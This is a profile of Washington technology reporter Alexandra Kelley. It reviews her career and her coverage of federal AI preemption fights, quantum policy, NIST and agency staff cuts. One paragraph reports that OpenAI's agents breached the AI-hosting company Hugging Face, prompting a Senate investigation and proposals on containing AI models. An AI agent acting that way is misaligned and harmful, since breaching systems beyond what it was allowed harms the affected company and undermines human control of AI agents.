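# Alexandra Kelley: career and reporting on US federal technology policy

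## Education, earlier jobs and the move to Nextgov/FCW

Alexandra Kelley is a Washington journalist who covers emerging technology for Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on technology in the US government. She writes mostly about artificial intelligence, but also about quantum technology and the federal science agencies. Nextgov/FCW belongs to GovExec, which also publishes Government Executive (on the running of federal agencies), Defense One (on the military) and Route Fifty (on state and local government). All three also carry some of her stories.

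The publication's mission statement, reproduced by Alpha Events, lists its subjects as cybersecurity, IT modernisation, AI and other new technologies, government purchasing, and the laws and officials behind them. Its likely readers include people who run, buy or sell government computer systems. They are the main audience for a story Kelley wrote in the late summer of 2026 about the preview release of a Microsoft data platform for certain federal cloud customers. Her weekly round-ups of technology bills would also suit congressional staff and lobbyists.

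### Kenyon College, Market News International and The Hill

Kelley graduated in 2017 from Kenyon College, a liberal arts college in Ohio. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation with a Washington office, once awarded her a media fellowship. Its profile of her lists her degree as English and includes two earlier employers, The Hill and Market News International, without dates.

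Kelley probably worked at Market News International, a news service for financial markets, before she joined The Hill. Her Nextgov/FCW biography lists The Hill as her most recent job before the current one and describes her as covering the coronavirus there "since late 2019". If she joined Market News International after college and left before starting at The Hill, she worked there sometime in the two and a half years between graduation and the end of 2019. Neither profile lists the subjects she covered at Market News International.

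Kelley covered breaking news at The Hill, a newspaper and website on Congress and national politics. According to the biography, her work there included "quantitative subjects" such as Big Tech (the largest American technology companies) and the economy, and then the pandemic. The biography's "late 2019" is a little early for pandemic coverage, since the Chinese city of Wuhan reported its first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019 and the World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March 2020. She may have picked up the story within days, or the phrase may be loose and mark her arrival at the paper. Either way, she seems to have been at The Hill by about the start of 2020, and technology companies were already part of her work.

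### The move to Nextgov

No published profile gives the year Kelley joined Nextgov. Her report on the United Nations resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024, is among the oldest stories in her Defense One author archive. She therefore changed jobs at some point between early 2020 and early 2024.

Two small clues favour the earlier part of that range. The phrase "since late 2019" sounds as if it was written during the pandemic. The Heinrich Böll Foundation also places her at "Nextgov" without mentioning FCW, which suggests that its profile predates the merger of the two publications. Neither clue is strong on its own, and people often keep using an old name as shorthand.

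The three oldest stories in the Defense One list appear below the United Nations report, though they are not necessarily her first for Nextgov. Two of them deal with subjects she also covered later. In one, an official from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and measurements, explained why people who work on AI need a shared understanding of words such as "bias". The other was about the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI tools, largely against threats that also involve AI.

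### FCW, GovExec and the merger

FCW, originally Federal Computer Week, came to GovExec from another trade publisher, 1105 Media, apparently in 2021. The evidence for that year is the job history of one FCW editor, a member of the National Academy of Public Administration. The academy lists the editor as a general manager at 1105 Media until 2021 and as general manager of GovExec's "Government Technology Brands" from that year. It names both companies for the editor's time as editor-in-chief of FCW, from 2013 to 2022, so the editor seems to have moved to GovExec with the magazine. It also names both for the editor's time as editor of GCN, a related title, from 2014 to 2022.

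The merger with Nextgov is harder to date. Both editorships ended in 2022, which could reflect a reorganisation around that time. But the editor also became president of GovExec 360, a GovExec division, that year, so the change could equally have been due to a promotion. These dates show only that FCW still had its own editor-in-chief until 2022.

Kelley's work seems to have changed little after the merger. The Heinrich Böll Foundation calls her a "reporter" on emerging technologies and policy at Nextgov, with a focus on AI, cybersecurity, data privacy and security, and quantum information science. At Nextgov/FCW she is a staff correspondent covering "emerging technology", which includes the same subjects. The difference in titles is weak evidence of a promotion, because an outside foundation would naturally use the general word "reporter".

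The profiles do not contradict each other and differ mostly in what they omit. The GovExec biography leaves out Market News International, the fellowship and the subject of her degree, while the foundation's profile does not mention the pandemic. The same GovExec paragraph appears on GovExec's own Government Executive site, Defense One and Route Fifty (Route Fifty drops the job title), so the four sites count as one source. The paragraph is also out of date, as it still lists The Hill as her "most recent post" years after she left.

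### The Transatlantic Media Fellowship

Kelley's fellowship from the Heinrich Böll Foundation is a sponsored reporting trip. Each year the foundation chooses a few journalists from the United States and Europe and sponsors independent trips across the Atlantic to research stories. Journalists in any medium can apply, but their stories must relate to one of the foundation's fields, which are climate and energy, democracy and social policy, foreign and security policy, technology and digital policy, and global development. Kelley's beat fits the technology field most obviously, but her profile doesn't list a project or a year.

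No article from Kelley's trip has come to light. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's list of fellows' work, with entries from January 2023 to May 2025, includes nothing by her. It does include several 2023 pieces by another fellow, Gopal Ratnam, on the European Union's draft AI law, data privacy and audits of AI systems, which give a fair idea of what a technology reporter might write after such a trip. Kelley may have travelled outside those years, or published her work somewhere the foundation did not list.

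### Her present post

Kelley was still a staff correspondent in September 2026. Her latest story with a firm date, from 24 August, is *GSA begins quantum security efforts for digital and physical systems* (Kelley, 2026). It covers how the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, is preparing for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Her Nextgov/FCW archive lists eighteen newer stories, all undated.

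In the newest of these stories by Kelley, four lawmakers call for the House of Representatives to cancel an "upcoming" recess and use the time to legislate on AI. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios on 11 September that a letter had urged the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to do this. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported for NPR on 18 September that the House had left early for the recess and would not return until after the November elections. Kelley's story was therefore almost certainly published between those two dates, or very near them.

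She therefore published eighteen stories, two of them with her colleague Edward Graham, in at most about twenty-five days, or roughly five a week. That is the output of a full-time reporter, so she can safely be described as working at Nextgov/FCW up to the middle of September 2026. She may have changed jobs since then, but there is no sign of it.

### One report, two headlines

Kelley's articles are harder to count over a longer period, because GovExec's sites republish one another's work, sometimes under new headlines. Her report on job cuts at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's repository of research and development, appears on Government Executive as "Defense tech office cuts staff down to 40" and on Defense One as "Pentagon slashes staff of R&D repository by nearly 80%". One summary includes a Pentagon spokesperson's remark about the centre's "core statutory mission",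 and the other includes the administration's complaint that the centre had lost focus. They are almost certainly the same report, since the figures are consistent: if 40 people remain after a cut of nearly 80%, the centre had a little under 200 before.

Two other duplicates are easier to catch because their headlines match. A story on Homeland Security's guidance for AI in critical infrastructure appears on both of those sites, and one on the Presidential AI Challenge, a Trump administration education programme, appears on Government Executive and Route Fifty. The three archives show twenty headlines each, or sixty in total. Removing identical headlines leaves fifty-eight, but there are at most fifty-seven different articles.

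That error is small, but it grows quickly once the count includes Nextgov/FCW's archive. Kelley works for Nextgov/FCW, so most of her stories on the sister sites presumably ran there too, and a tally across all four sites would count much of her work twice. Shared bylines also inflate the total. Kelley co-wrote four of the twenty stories on Government Executive, including one with Eric Katz and David DiMolfetta on the dismissal of 168 National Science Foundation employees.

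The archives are also a poor guide to how often Kelley publishes. Twenty headlines cover about a month at Nextgov/FCW but well over a year at Defense One, where editors take only stories that suit a military readership. Editors' choices also affect what her beat appears to be. From Defense One alone, she would look like a defence reporter with an interest in quantum networks. On Route Fifty she seems to write mainly about whether states may regulate AI, and on Government Executive many of her stories cover resignations, firings and budget cuts. The Nextgov/FCW list is the closest to her ordinary work, and the site files thirteen of those twenty stories under artificial intelligence.

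## Reporting on federal AI policy

Kelley's AI stories are mostly about government decisions, such as a vote, an executive order or a new rule for agencies. She seldom explains how the technology works. Her Route Fifty stories mainly cover the dispute over state AI laws. They usually give the day of the event they cover, so readers can follow the dispute in order.

### The moratorium in Congress

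The dispute is about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, traces this power to the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law or when Congress intends to be the only regulator in a field. Congress can also expressly forbid states to enforce certain laws, which is called express preemption. The House of Representatives included such a ban in its 2025 budget bill. For ten years, it would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

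Kelley reported the case for the ban in Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025). Rep. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, made it at a GovExec event on 21 May 2025, hours before the House passed the bill. He argued that a small company that builds a product under one state's rules and then sells it elsewhere meets different rules in each state and ends up in "regulatory purgatory". He expected federal rules to follow eventually. On the sidelines, he told Kelley that judges and juries would have to interpret subjective terms, a problem that federal rules would face too.

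Kelley took the objections from written sources. More than 140 consumer protection groups had told House leaders in a letter that states were already acting against harms such as algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat some groups of people unfairly. McCormick's argument does not really resolve their objection, because the ban would have replaced fifty sets of rules with none until Congress wrote some. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals said the ban seemed to cover laws like Colorado's, which singles out high-risk AI systems, but that its effect on states' rules for their own use of AI was unclear. His point was probably the most useful part of the article for Route Fifty's readers in state government.

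On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Kelley covered the vote in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had first tried to negotiate a five-year version with Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. When the talks failed, she and three colleagues from both parties proposed cutting the provision. By then, states that enforced AI laws risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Kelley gave the example of Tennessee, which might have had to stop enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education.

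In statements to Nextgov/FCW, Cruz said that the text preserved states' power to protect consumers and content creators, while Blackburn said that the wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. Kelley does not quote the provision, so her readers could not check who was right. She quotes Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who were both pleased with the result. Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, was more conciliatory in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, saying that the result left room to work on a national framework.

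The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted with the majority in the end. McCormick answered "100%" when asked later that month whether he would keep pushing for the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Congress' AI moratorium isn't dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025). The site does not list that story under Kelley's name.

### Trump's order and the Republican split

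President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Kelley's report on the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025, Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025), opens by describing it as an order to "federally preempt" state AI regulations. That is a little loose, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and the steps she goes on to list are less direct:

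- The Commerce Department would have 90 days to identify state laws that got in the way of federal AI policy.
- A new task force under the attorney general would challenge those laws.
- States with "onerous" laws would lose some of the money from a federal broadband programme.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws.
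- White House officials would draft recommendations for a law that Congress could pass.

The exemptions Kelley reports, for child safety, data-centre permits and states' own use of AI, applied to the last step, where they limited what the White House would ask Congress for. It is not obvious that they also limited the lawsuits or the loss of funding.

Kelley quoted two opponents and three supporters of the order. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to debate a federal standard, and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused the White House of listening only to Big Tech executives. Two trade associations welcomed the order. The third supporter, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, thought that fifty sets of technical rules would be "self-sabotage", but he wanted states to keep their traditional powers over fraud, privacy, consumer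 protection and crime. Much of the later argument is about how to separate those powers from the technical rules.

The lawsuits proved a slow method. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group that thinks Congress should settle the matter, pointed out in June that each suit can challenge only one law. In Colorado, the Justice Department had relied on a private company, X.AI, to sue, and would find it harder to bring cases alone.

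Republicans differed over the roles of federal and state AI law. In February 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte of California told Nextgov/FCW that the moratorium "was never intended to be a long-term solution". Kelley reported in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026) that Obernolte wanted a national framework that would work alongside state law.

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, went further at a conference in Washington on 19 February. In Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026), Kelley reported that Cox accepted Trump's aim of competing with China in building models, but claimed authority over what companies then sold to children in Utah, such as "sexualized chatbots". He expected the Supreme Court to support him. He also wanted technology companies to pay for their own data centres.

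Cox is the only person Kelley quotes in that article, and she leaves out a dispute that helps to explain his remarks. The Utah radio station KUER reported in *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) that the White House had sent Utah a memo opposing an AI child-safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, and calling it "unfixable". Two months earlier, Trump's order had put child safety among the subjects that a federal law should leave to the states. The White House evidently interpreted that exemption more narrowly than its wording suggested.

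### The White House framework and child safety

On 20 March 2026, the White House released the recommendations that Trump's order had called for. Kelley described them the same day or soon after in Nextgov/FCW's *White House releases regulatory vision for AI* (2026). The seven headings were child protection, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, education and the workforce, and the preemption of "cumbersome" state laws. The administration recommended that Congress create no new AI regulator and leave the work to existing agencies, each in its own field. It also said that training AI on copyrighted material was legal, but that the courts would make the final decision.

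Federal law would preempt state laws that imposed "undue burdens". States could still decide how they used AI, and would keep control of subjects they were well placed to govern. Kelley also quotes a much broader test, that states should not act against "the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Read literally, this test could rule out almost any state law that slowed an AI company down.

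House Republican leaders promised to follow the framework, and two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and NetChoice, praised it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the framework would override state laws while urging Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for AI companies when their products harm children. If Congress did both, families would have fewer state protections and no new federal right to sue in their place. This objection is stronger than the general complaint about Big Tech, and it concerns child safety, the subject on which the administration most wanted agreement.

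Kelley's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI legislation* (Route Fifty, 2026) covered remarks at a technology conference in Washington on 24 March, where officials presented child safety as the way to get a national AI law passed. Child safety is the first heading in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called child safety "probably the most salient area" and said parents should decide what was right for their children. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted a single framework that protected children and avoided "a patchwork of state regulations".

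Kelley's article is mostly about whether Republicans would try to combine the moratorium with child-safety legislation. She cites a Washington Post report that officials and Republican lawmakers were considering adding it to existing bills, mainly the Kids Online Safety Act and an update to the federal law on children's online privacy. Tony Samp, who leads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told her that adding the moratorium would make a package harder to pass. An unnamed industry source saw support in both parties for protecting children from AI but "no consensus around blanket preemption".

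The article's one clear mistake is Kelley's statement that Blackburn's 2025 amendment would have imposed the ten-year moratorium. The amendment removed the moratorium, as Kelley had reported at the time.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. In exchange, large AI developers would have to publish their safety plans and hire independent auditors to check that they followed them. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), which may not be Kelley's work, also reported that the House Democrats' own AI commission had rejected the draft. Carson said it would turn the "floor" under state AI laws into a ceiling. State lawmakers were also worried, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

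As of December 2026, Congress has not settled whether to override the states' AI laws. McDaniel reported that the House began its pre-election recess in September without acting on AI.

### How agencies buy and use AI

Kelley also reports on the federal government as a customer for AI. These stories repeatedly involve the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to buy and use technology. The meaning of "bias" in them changes with the administration. In the oldest story on GovExec's list, from before Trump returned to office in January 2025, Markey and Sen. Chuck Schumer asked OMB for stronger measures against algorithms that discriminate. In a later one, written after the government shutdown began in October 2025, OMB explained how agencies should make sure that the large language models they buy do not produce "woke" outputs. The senators were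 worried about unfair decisions, while the Trump administration was worried about political slant.

Several advocacy groups also cited bias, along with vulnerabilities in the program, in a letter asking OMB to bar Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from federal work. Kelley's story about the letter appears a little below the shutdown story in the archive, so it is somewhat older. So is her report on a lawsuit by the nonprofit Democracy Forward, which seeks records from four agencies showing whether and how they used AI to carry out Trump administration policies. The suit does not establish that any of them did.

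Kelley also covered a dispute over government purchasing between the Trump administration and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In her March 2026 article on the White House framework, she mentions that Trump had told all agencies on 27 February to remove Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide autonomous weapons. Around the end of August, she reported on Nextgov/FCW that a judge in Northern California had found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation". The dispute was about the conditions a seller may set, unlike the case of Grok, which critics wanted the government to drop because of its faults.

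Kelley has also covered practical obstacles to agencies' use of AI. One story covers a report by Google's public-sector business, which found that most federal AI projects were still pilots and that security concerns were holding them back. Google sells AI to agencies, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. During the shutdown, Kelley reported that agencies could still get AI tools through a government-wide purchasing scheme but might lack the money or staff to use them.

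### AI as a security risk

Kelley's earlier stories on AI risk, which Defense One republished, are mostly about what people might do with the technology. One covers a Department of Homeland Security report on chemical and biological threats. The department considered the need for a laboratory a hurdle for anyone trying to make a weapon with AI's help. But "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers remotely, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. The danger therefore depends on how well these labs check orders as well as on what information AI models can provide.

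The department's November 2024 guidance on critical infrastructure covered how to protect essential services that use AI. An advisory board on AI safety and security helped write it.

Kelley also covered an international and a federal attempt to set limits on AI. The first was a United Nations General Assembly resolution in March 2024, which the United States led and more than 120 countries supported, including China. Wide agreement was easier to reach because such resolutions are not binding. The second was a classified memo on AI and national security, which Kelley wrote about before President Biden received it. She reported that it was expected to propose rules against using AI in certain situations. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, and the White House published most of it.

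By late summer 2026, Kelley was writing about things AI systems had already done. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a committee investigation into how OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach also led Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek to add rules on containing AI models to a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act. People familiar with the talks told Kelley that senior members of the Senate Commerce Committee disagreed about how a separate bill should deal with "catastrophic risk".

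Industry leaders then called publicly for slower development, and Kelley reported that Trump had restated his support for AI. Her story probably dates from around mid-September, since *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) covered the same disagreement on 15 September. Garekar adds that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

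### Her own views

None of this establishes what Kelley thinks about AI. Six of her articles on the dispute over state laws (those on McCormick, the Senate vote, Trump's order, Cox, the White House framework and child safety) quote seventeen people by name. Seven are elected politicians, five of them Republicans, and two are White House officials. The other eight work for advocacy groups, research organisations, trade and professional associations, or a law firm. Cox is the only state official among the seventeen, which is a gap in coverage of a dispute over state powers. None of the six articles quotes a state legislator, a state attorney general, a named spokesperson for an AI developer or a technical researcher.

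Opponents of the moratorium dominate the article about its defeat, while supporters of the White House framework outnumber critics in the article about its release. It is normal in news reporting for the balance of opinion to change with the event, and this isn't evidence of a preference in either article.

Her own wording reveals little more about her views. She calls the moratorium "controversial" and writes that AI's uncertain future makes good laws "notoriously difficult" to draft. People on either side could accept both descriptions. The quotation marks around "biased" and "cumbersome" in the headlines only attribute those words to the administration, and editors often write headlines.

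None of the eighty headlines in Kelley's archives on GovExec's four sites is filed as opinion or commentary. But those lists cover only part of her work and would not include an interview or a podcast. If she has stated a view on AI risk or regulation, she is more likely to have done so in one of those than in her news reports.

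## Reporting on quantum technology, standards and science agencies

Kelley explains more of the science in her quantum stories than in her AI stories, perhaps because fewer of her readers already know it. An ordinary computer stores information as bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both (a "superposition"). It could be far faster than any ordinary computer at certain problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking common kinds of encryption. A quantum network carries qubits, usually as particles of light in optical fibre.

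### Argonne and Oak Ridge

Kelley explains quantum technology most fully in Defense One's *So you want to build a quantum computer?* (2024), which she reported from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. She spoke to five scientists there, whose work covers most of the obstacles to a quantum network.

Alan Dibos, a materials scientist, looks for substances that can hold a qubit. He likes erbium, a rare-earth metal, because its ions keep their quantum state for a relatively long time. He wants to transfer that state to a photon, or "flying qubit", which can travel. Rajkumar Kettimuthu, a computer scientist, works on sending those photons through fibre. Ordinary traffic in the same fibre can ruin the signal, so Argonne and its partners test their equipment on a "dark" fibre that carries nothing else.

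Salman Habib, who directs Argonne's computational science division, was the most sceptical of the five. He thought a quantum machine that could process information nearly as well as a classical one was about two decades away. He also told Kelley that quantum computers were almost useless for tasks involving a lot of data, because nobody could feed the data in. He said they would suit problems that are easy to specify, particularly in chemistry and materials science.

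Kelley's description of a qubit is slightly inaccurate. She writes that it can represent "any value between 0 and 1 simultaneously", as though it stored a continuous number. The mixture of 0 and 1 can vary continuously, but measuring the qubit gives only a 0 or a 1.

Kelley reported in *Oak Ridge announces new quantum computing installation* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee would host a quantum computer from the Australian company Quantum Brilliance and connect it to conventional supercomputers. The company makes its processors from synthetic diamond, which is so rigid that heat barely shakes its atoms. The qubits can therefore work at room temperature, without the bulky cooling that many rival designs need.

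Kelley quotes only a laboratory official and the company's chief executive, and her story includes no outside opinion and doesn't give the number of qubits. It closely follows the subject of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own announcement, *Quantum Brilliance, ORNL pioneer quantum-classical hybrid computing*. Defense One's *Oak Ridge is using diamonds to marry quantum, classical computers* (2025) is a shorter version of her story that omits an opening claim about "large gains in computational power", which nobody had yet demonstrated on the new machine.

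### DARPA and New Mexico's networks

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, is trying to make quantum and conventional networks work together through a programme called QuANET. Kelley interviewed the programme's manager, Allyson O'Brien, for Nextgov/FCW's *DARPA aims for interoperability between classic and quantum communication* (2025). QuANET began in March 2024 and should last five years. Its main product is a quantum version of the network card that connects a laptop to the internet.

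O'Brien wanted existing networks to carry precise time signals and data from quantum sensors, a narrower aim than the phrase "quantum internet" suggests. She was not yet trying to connect quantum computers. One possible use is monitoring a communication line for interference without giving up much of its bandwidth. Kelley quotes O'Brien at length but nobody else, so the article has no independent judgement of whether the plan would work.

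Defense One's *DARPA wants to hook tomorrow's quantum gear into today's networks* (2025) is an edited version of the same interview. It expands QuANET as "quantum networks", a small mistake that an editor seems to have introduced, since Kelley's original correctly has "quantum augmented network".

DARPA reported in *QuANET advances practical quantum networking* that its QuANET researchers had sent three images, one of them a cat drawn in text characters, over quantum links. The teams later met to plan tests for the second phase, and an event to combine their systems was due in September 2026, according to NIST's *DARPA Quantum-Augmented Networking Workshop*.

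Two of Kelley's other stories are about Qunnect, a company that makes quantum networking equipment. The first, Route Fifty's *New Mexico unveils quantum telecom network* (2025), covers ABQ-Net, a network in Albuquerque where start-ups can test their products. The network relies on entanglement, which links particles so that measurements on them give related results even when they are far apart. Kelley adds some national context and reuses a remark by Kettimuthu on the difficulty of scaling up, noting that it dates from September 2024. The other people she quotes are a senator from New Mexico, an investor in the network and Qunnect's chief executive, Noel Goddard, all of whom had reason to praise it.

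The word "unveils" was premature, and Kelley doesn't make clear that the network was not yet running. Qunnect (2025) announced on 19 November that it "will deploy" its equipment on existing fibre, and Qunnect (2026) reported that the network went live only the following February, with two active nodes. Rob Black, New Mexico's economic development secretary, wrote in *New Mexico Is Building the Quantum Economy* that four companies had since become the network's first commercial users.

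In August 2026, Kelley covered a DARPA contract with Qunnect in Defense One's *DARPA funds advancements in quantum networking*. The money will help the company improve the part of its system that corrects distortions in light travelling through fibre. Heat, wind and vibration can disturb the light's polarisation (the direction in which its waves oscillate). Goddard compared the correction to noise-cancelling headphones.

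Almost everything in this story comes from the company. Kelley asked DARPA, which declined to comment, and Qunnect would not disclose the contract's value. Goddard told her that the contract was a Small Business Innovation Research award, a federal scheme for small companies, which suggests a fairly modest sum. Kelley cites no outside support for Goddard's claim that Qunnect sells the only commercial product of its kind. A second quotation, about the company's "early commitment" to existing infrastructure, also appears word for word in The Quantum Insider's *DARPA Funds Qunnect to Improve Quantum Network Reliability* (2026). It evidently came from a prepared statement, though Kelley introduces it only with "Goddard said". She also dates QuANET's unveiling to 2025, a year after the start date in her earlier report.

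### The quantum orders and the White House summit

President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026. Kelley alone wrote the report on the signing, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026). She and David DiMolfetta, who covers cybersecurity and intelligence, wrote the story that preceded it, Nextgov/FCW's *White House expected to direct intelligence agencies to protect quantum research* (2026).

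The joint story relied on four anonymous people and a written summary, or "readout", that Nextgov/FCW had seen, and it proved largely accurate. Two of the sources thought an order might be ready that Monday. One expected a pair of orders, and Trump signed two. The story's main prediction was that the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to protect quantum research from foreign spies. The signed order expanded an FBI-led counterintelligence team for that purpose, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026).

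The reporters also explained why spies might want the research now, years before anyone has a machine that can break modern encryption. Michael McLaughlin, a former counterintelligence chief at US Cyber Command, told them that the field is small and open. A foreign government could recruit a researcher or buy a laboratory and save years of work.

The first order aims to put a quantum computer for scientific research in an Energy Department facility. The second requires a move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that a quantum computer should not be able to break. Critical and high-impact systems must change how they agree on secret keys by 2030 and how they sign data digitally by 2031. The deadlines come well before most experts expect a quantum computer that can break current encryption, because an adversary can collect encrypted data today and decrypt it later. The General Services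 Administration's preparations, which Kelley covered in August, are part of this move.

Kelley confuses two kinds of quantum computer near the top of her report on the signing. She writes that the research order prioritises a "cryptographically-relevant" computer, which would mean one able to break encryption, but later calls it "scientifically-relevant", the term Energy Secretary Chris Wright used at the ceremony. Wright promised an error-corrected machine of that kind before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Habib's two-decade forecast was for a more capable computer, so the two forecasts do not strictly conflict, but the gap is wide enough that an independent scientist would have been worth quoting. Apart from Trump, Kelley quotes only two officials and two company executives.

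Two weeks later, Kelley's *White House to host quantum tech summit with industry Tuesday* (2026) previewed a closed-door meeting on 7 July. *White House to Convene Quantum Industry Summit as Administration Pushes Innovation Agenda*, The Quantum Insider's summary of her story, noted that Nextgov/FCW had obtained the agenda. The agenda listed senior officials from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the National Science Foundation, but on the afternoon before the meeting it still had no names for the sessions on industry, supply chains and the workforce.

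The summit took place, with nearly 100 participants. In Semafor's *Trump's sober approach to quantum*, an attendee said officials had stressed domestic supply chains and the move to new encryption.

### Definitions and AI testing at NIST

NIST leads the work on post-quantum encryption, and Kelley has also covered its work on AI. Her December 2023 story about a talk by Elham Tabassi of NIST covered the need for shared AI terms. Defense One published it as *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023), and Washington Technology as *Why NIST is prioritizing creating a dictionary of AI development* (2023).

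Tabassi's example, "bias", was a good choice. To a statistician, bias is a systematic error in one direction, while a civil-rights lawyer would probably think of unfair treatment of a group. If a standard requires companies to measure bias without specifying which kind, two companies could comply by testing for different things.

NIST already had a glossary by the time of Kelley's story. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Schwartz, Fontana and Hall, 2023) had described nine months earlier how the agency compiled it. The glossary was meant to help organisations that use NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risks understand one another.

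The glossary was still a beta version in a spreadsheet in July 2026, and NIST promised a final release "at a later date" on its *Glossary* page. NIST has made more progress elsewhere. Its experts worked with European colleagues on a second edition of a shared vocabulary, NIST's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The agency is also trying to speed up AI standards with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with public input and then gives to the private-sector bodies that develop voluntary standards.

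Kelley's other NIST story on AI covers the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which the agency set up in November 2024. According to her summary in the Defense One archive, the taskforce was meant to bring together experts from across the government to test AI models in sensitive areas. An AI developer may not know enough about nuclear weapons, for instance, to judge whether a model's answer about them is dangerous, and much of what the government knows is classified.

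NIST's AI Safety Institute ran the task force. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had it focus more on competitiveness. The center kept the job of testing models for national-security risks, so the task force's purpose survived the change of administration, though it is less clear how far the group itself remained intact.

### The 2025 staff cuts

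In 2025, Kelley also covered the loss of staff at the agencies that fund or carry out much of this work. The headlines and summaries in the GovExec and Defense One archives show what kind of evidence she and her colleagues had:

| Subject | Byline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 168 dismissals at the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Katz, Kelley and DiMolfetta | An internal email from an NSF worker to colleagues |
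| Resignation of the NSF's director | Kelley | The director's statements to staff and to the public |
| Hundreds of dismissals at the National Nuclear Security Administration | Kelley | Unnamed sources |
| Planned cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Kelley and DiMolfetta | Unnamed "people familiar" |
| Effects of a spending freeze on national laboratories | Kelley | Four laboratory directors at a House hearing |
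| Criticism of cuts to the NSF's funding and staff | Kelley | A letter to congressional leaders from former heads of the NSF and its board |

The email about the NSF, whose sender complained that the director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had been "conveniently absent", is good evidence of anger inside the agency. It doesn't show what Panchanathan was doing at the time or whether he could have prevented the dismissals. The NSF took back about half of the 168 workers in early March. Panchanathan resigned in April and confirmed his resignation in two statements.

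The nuclear agency, part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Officials had reason to play down dismissals there, so anonymous sources may have been the only way to report them promptly. The administration withdrew most of the dismissals within days. Kelley's story therefore covers the initial decision but not how many people ultimately lost their jobs.

The anonymous sources in the CISA story are harder to judge because they were making a forecast. They expected "comprehensive" cuts "in coming days". The agency did lose roughly a third of its staff that year, but many people left through voluntary schemes. The sources seem to have been right that CISA would shrink a great deal, but less exact about how and when. Kelley and DiMolfetta already knew the agency well, having reported earlier that its director, Jen Easterly, would leave on Inauguration Day.

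### Conference panels

Alpha Events' conference programme *Quantum.Tech USA 2025* lists Kelley as a "Tech Reporter" for two panels. The first, on the opening day of the main conference, was about how to keep the United States ahead of other countries, particularly China, in quantum technology. The second, the next afternoon, was about how federal agencies were dealing with quantum threats to security.

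Her listing is headed "June 2026, Massachusetts", which probably comes from a later edition. Alpha Events' full programme gives the dates as 14–16 April 2025 and the venue as a hotel in Washington. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Advance Quantum Use Cases to Maintain Competitive Advantage* (2025) confirms that the conference took place in Washington.

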